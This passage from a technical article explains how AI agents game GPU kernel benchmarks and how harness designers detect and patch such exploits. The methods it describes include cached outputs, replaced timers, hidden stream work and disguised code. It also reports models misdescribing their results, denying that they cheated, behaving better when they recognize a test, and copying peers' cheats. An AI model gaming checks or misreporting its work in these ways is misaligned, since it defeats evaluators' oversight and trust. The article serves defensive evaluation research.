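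Baronio and colleagues had to tighten their rules for a similar reason. On tasks that chain several operations, their model wrote kernels for easy steps such as ReLU and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that contained a PyTorch functional operator. This prevents the shortcut, but it also rejects a legitimate program that speeds up one step and uses PyTorch for another that PyTorch already does well.

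Runtime checks test what the code does instead of what it contains. *CANN Bench* gives performance credit only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the processor. This catches a kernel that is never called but misses one that only copies a result, which does run, so the benchmark also prohibits passing the task to an existing library.

A language-model judge reads the code and decides whether it does the task. Lin and colleagues use one for patterns that are hard to write as rules, such as answer caches keyed by content and unauthorized file access. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks that made it easy: judges, hidden tests, and a detector of edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. However, an exploit that depends on how PyTorch assigns streams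 is harder to recognize in source code than a hard-coded answer.

Human reviewers can weigh context that the other inspections lack, but they can also be misled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs in which a grader had accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating, and at first suspected the grader rather than the model. The model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, slightly but enough to matter. A reviewer, human or not, should therefore judge the code before reading the optimizer's explanation.

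| Inspection | What it examines | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source rules | The text of the code | Function names built at run time, machine code stored as text |
| Runtime checks | Kernels, threads and functions during observed runs | Different behaviour in other runs, and anything the check doesn't record |
| Language-model judge | The purpose of the code, as far as the model understands it | Disguised code, misleading comments |
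| Human review | Code, measurements and context | Most submissions, because reviewers have time for only a few |

### The tally from SOL-ExecBench

Lin and colleagues used runtime checks and a language-model judge to screen submissions while AI agents worked on the benchmark's 235 problems. The two layers rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
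| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation in lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other: parallel execution through a PyTorch feature, work skipped after the first check, background threads | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming each submission counts once. Reduced precision makes up 44% of the rejections, and whether it counts as cheating depends on the task's rules. Without it, the rate is about 8.1%. The tally doesn't separate rejections by the judge from rejections by the runtime checks, so a designer can't use it to decide which layer to build first.

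Sharing solutions between agents may have affected these counts. After each round, Lin and colleagues showed all valid solutions to the next group of agents, so an exploit that got past the checks could spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of spread with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, as did 34% of those that saw one an AI reviewer had rejected. A search should therefore delete rejected candidates from the shared record instead of keeping them with a warning label.

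### KernelGuard before and after

Baslak and colleagues deployed KernelGuard in three live kernel competitions for AMD hardware. It combines expert-written rules, conservative speed-of-light limits and a judge that can use tools. When the judge flags an exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes a new rule, which takes little compute to run and is easy for people to check.

Over 32 days the competitions received 182,798 submissions. Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were hacks, compared with about 1,414 expected at the old rate.

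Chance alone is a poor explanation for a difference that large, but the comparison has other problems. The count includes only recognized hacks, so the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share that the organizers recognize. Suppose they recognized 90% of hacks at first, but only 30% after entrants learned to avoid the rules. The true rate would then have fallen from 3.83% to 1.24%, about a third of its old level, while the measured rate fell to about a ninth.

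The submissions also aren't independent. A single agent can submit variants of one exploit thousands of times, so the rate could fall because a few entrants stopped submitting exploits. The organizers can count that as a success for KernelGuard if those entrants stopped because they expected it to catch them, but not if they stopped because they had finished optimizing.

The figures are good evidence that recognized exploits became rarer, but much weaker evidence about how much hacking remained or what caused the fall. To estimate how much remained, the organizers could have reviewers examine random samples of accepted submissions from both periods without telling them which period each came from. If a sample of 400 later submissions contained no hacks, the true rate among accepted submissions from that period would probably be below 0.75%. Introducing KernelGuard in one competition at a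 time would help separate its effect from those of other changes.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Inspection usually begins after somebody has used an exploit. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues presented a way to look for exploits before anyone uses them. They first measured how common the problem is by telling three AI models to pass the checkers for 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the tasks. Without being given the checkers' code, the models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%).

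Many tasks had several weaknesses. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Some agents replaced the program that reports the resolutions, others installed empty packages, and others started a dummy process under the right name. Blocking one of these exploits would have left the other two open.

The repair method therefore repeats, with three AI agents in turn:

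1. The hacker tries up to three times to pass without doing the task. If it fails every time, the loop stops.
2. The fixer edits a copy of the checker to block the exploit that worked.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. If not, the loop restores the old checker and shows the fixer what went wrong.

Fixers working on different tasks share their patches. The final checker for KernelBench's first task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

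The solver is needed because a checker could stop every attack by rejecting everything. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution as the solver to save time. The reference never calls load_inline, PyTorch's standard function for adding custom CUDA code, so it still passed when the fixers blocked that function, but honest kernels that used it failed. The table gives the results for attacks and honest kernels written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

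| Version of the checker | Successful attacks, with a known exploit as a hint | Successful attacks, no hint | Honest kernels accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, excessive restrictions relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, excessive restrictions relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

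The checker appeared nearly secure at round 5, mostly because of restrictions that also rejected every honest kernel. In round 11 a fixer tested its patches on an honest example, noticed the fault and corrected it, which raised acceptance to 94%, but later rounds reimported the faulty patch from the shared pool. Zhong and colleagues finally showed the fixer the honest kernels that had failed and had it relax the restrictions.

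The final 0% has limits too. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12x, so the table would omit a false speedup of 5x. Zhong and colleagues also wrote the attacks once and ran the same kernels against every version, so no attacker could adapt to the patches.

Patches worked less well on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied benchmark. Attacks without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, and attacks based on published exploits from 50% to 39%. Acceptance of honest solutions also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though an AI agent acted as solver. A patch is approved if it accepts one honest solution, but it may still reject others. In a task about repairing a logistic regression, for example, a fixer required the gradients to match a reference. This blocked programs that faked success, but also honest ones that added a standard penalty term.

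Some checkers can't be repaired. One task asks for a file to be overwritten several times before it is deleted, but from inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

### False alarms when cheating is rare

Inspectors also reject honest work, and the problem gets worse as cheating becomes rarer. Suppose a judge recognizes 95% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest submissions:

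| Share of submissions that are hacks | Share of flagged submissions that are hacks |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 99% |
| 3.45% | 63% |
| 0.37% | 15% |

The first row matches the successful runs in Zhong and colleagues' audit, where a judge classed 75% as hacks. They checked the first 49 environments with a suspected hack by hand and found no false positives. That is reassuring for runs by agents told to cheat, but it is weak evidence about a competition where nearly everybody is honest. The other two rows use KernelGuard's measured rates. Most of the submissions this judge flagged after the rate fell would be honest.

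A designer can reduce the damage by treating a flag as a reason to review the case. The published detector, SinatrasC's *KernelGuard*, has a default setting and a strict one that catches more and is meant for review. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, used four stages to audit AI agents on security challenges for the company Dreadnode. A judge read every transcript, a program searched for suspicious patterns, the judge reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided the remaining cases. The person looked especially for commands that seemed to steal the answer but were legitimate attacks on the practice target.

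A false alarm does more harm in a contest than in an automated search. The search loses one honest candidate and can generate another, but a contest may wrongly disqualify a person, so contestants need a way to appeal.

### Asking the optimizer not to cheat

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort. In 2025 METR tried several wordings on OpenAI's o3, including requests to solve the task as intended, and they made little difference.

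Kouremetis tested the idea on a larger scale a year later, with 22 models, 23 security challenges and three prompts. The first prompt didn't restrict cheating. The second told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately. The third listed prohibited actions, announced monitoring and threatened automatic failure. Agents cheated or tried to cheat in 33.0% of attempts with the first prompt (about 167 of 506) and 8.5% with the third (about 43 of 506).

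The strictest prompt prevented about three quarters of the cheating, but eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and four models cheated more under a warning. The method also changed, from searching the web for solutions to looking for answers in the test environment. The agents had web search throughout, and removing it would have stopped the web searches for every model and prompt.

The newest models cheat less in some tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, 6 December 2026) covers its results for these models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, 0.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus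 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

These rates can't be compared directly with Dreadnode's, because the models and tasks differ, and cheating rates depend heavily on the task. Gray Swan measured the same rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but on a benchmark that peralice helped develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. On a separate task, speeding up a Python library, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the harness timed.

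A low cheating rate may also be partly due to the model recognizing that it is being tested. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating on one task fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are very tentative, according to the post. If they hold up, a harness designer could use such a sentence as a simple defence, but should not expect a rate measured in an obvious test to apply elsewhere.

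Even 0.8% is too high for a harness to rely on when a search makes hundreds of attempts per problem.

### Penalizing the cheat or fixing the score

Once a harness detects a cheat, it can reject the candidate or subtract points, or the designer can remove the flaw that allowed the cheat. METR argued in 2025 that training a model against detected cheating may teach it to hide the cheating, and advised developers to patch the scoring function instead.

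Suppose an honest kernel scores 2, and a cached answer scores 10 if the detector misses it and 0 if the detector catches it. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of plainly written caches and 20% of disguised ones.

| Candidate | Average score | Average score with a further 10-point penalty | Score after a patch that gives each call a new input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest kernel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
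| Plain cache | 0.5 | −9 | At most 1 |
| Disguised cache | 8 | 6 | At most 1 |

The last column assumes that without its cache, the candidate is no faster than the baseline. The penalty makes the plain cache unattractive, but the disguised cache still scores best. To change that, the penalty would have to exceed 30 points, or 150 points if the detector caught only 5% of disguised caches. The patch works against both caches without having to detect them.

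The concern is most serious in training, because the reward changes the model. A search with a fixed model doesn't alter the model's tendencies, but it still keeps the candidates that pass the detector, and those are more likely to be disguised.

There is evidence that models conceal cheating, but not that penalties taught them to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Asking the optimizer whether it cheated therefore can't replace inspection.

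METR's advice is sound wherever a patch is possible. It doesn't help with a task like the secure deletion above, or with a ban on lower precision that can't be enforced by checking outputs alone. In those cases the harness has to reject what it detects, and it should explain a rejection only as much as an honest entrant needs. The designer can also keep a second detector whose verdicts never affect the score. If it flags more and more candidates that the first detector accepts, the optimizer is probably learning to evade the first.

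### Rescoring old results

After a repair, new scores cannot be compared with old ones. To rescore old entries, the organizer needs their source code, the version of the harness and a record of the hardware and software. Zhong and colleagues did a small-scale rescoring by running one fixed set of kernels against every version of their checker. SinatrasC's detector has an audit mode that compares old and new verdicts with the results of manual reviews.

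The fixed set should include legitimate kernels written in many styles as well as known exploits. The broken KernelBench checker would have scored perfectly on a set containing only exploits.

Rescoring is often practical. The median job in the *KREX* measurements took 2.6 seconds. At that rate, rescoring all 182,798 submissions to the AMD competitions would take about 132 hours on one GPU. The organizer should also retime the baseline, since a driver update may have changed its speed. The organizer can keep the old figures public with a notice that explains the fault, as SPEC did with the Intel results.

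A search that has already built on a false result is harder to repair. Removing one kernel from the record leaves in place the later kernels that copied its exploit, so the organizer has to rescore those too and may have to restart from the last sound candidate. In reinforcement learning, the false reward has already changed the model, and correcting the log doesn't undo the change.

### Whether to publish the harness

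Publishing the evaluation code lets outsiders find faults and check what a score measures. An outside user exposed the exploit in Sakana AI's results, and users on GitHub discovered the outputs that are computed only when inspected. Publication also helps attackers. In the competitions that KernelGuard protects, the evaluation code was public, and several exploits got past that code.

Keeping a harness private hides a flaw only until an optimizer finds it by trial and error, and it leaves fewer people looking for mistakes. Outsiders must also trust whoever runs a private test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

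For a kernel benchmark, it is usually best to publish the harness but keep the random seeds and held-out configurations secret. The designer should attack the harness before releasing it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist based on eight recurring flaws, along with BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to audit a benchmark.

Releasing working exploits requires more care than releasing the harness. Zhong and colleagues released thousands of successful attack runs and consider the added risk low because they used only public models. Vaid's results suggest a further risk, since agents often copied cheats merely because they had seen them. An organizer who finds a new exploit can first patch the harness and rescore the entries, then publish a description of the flaw while keeping the working code out of any record the optimizer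 reads.
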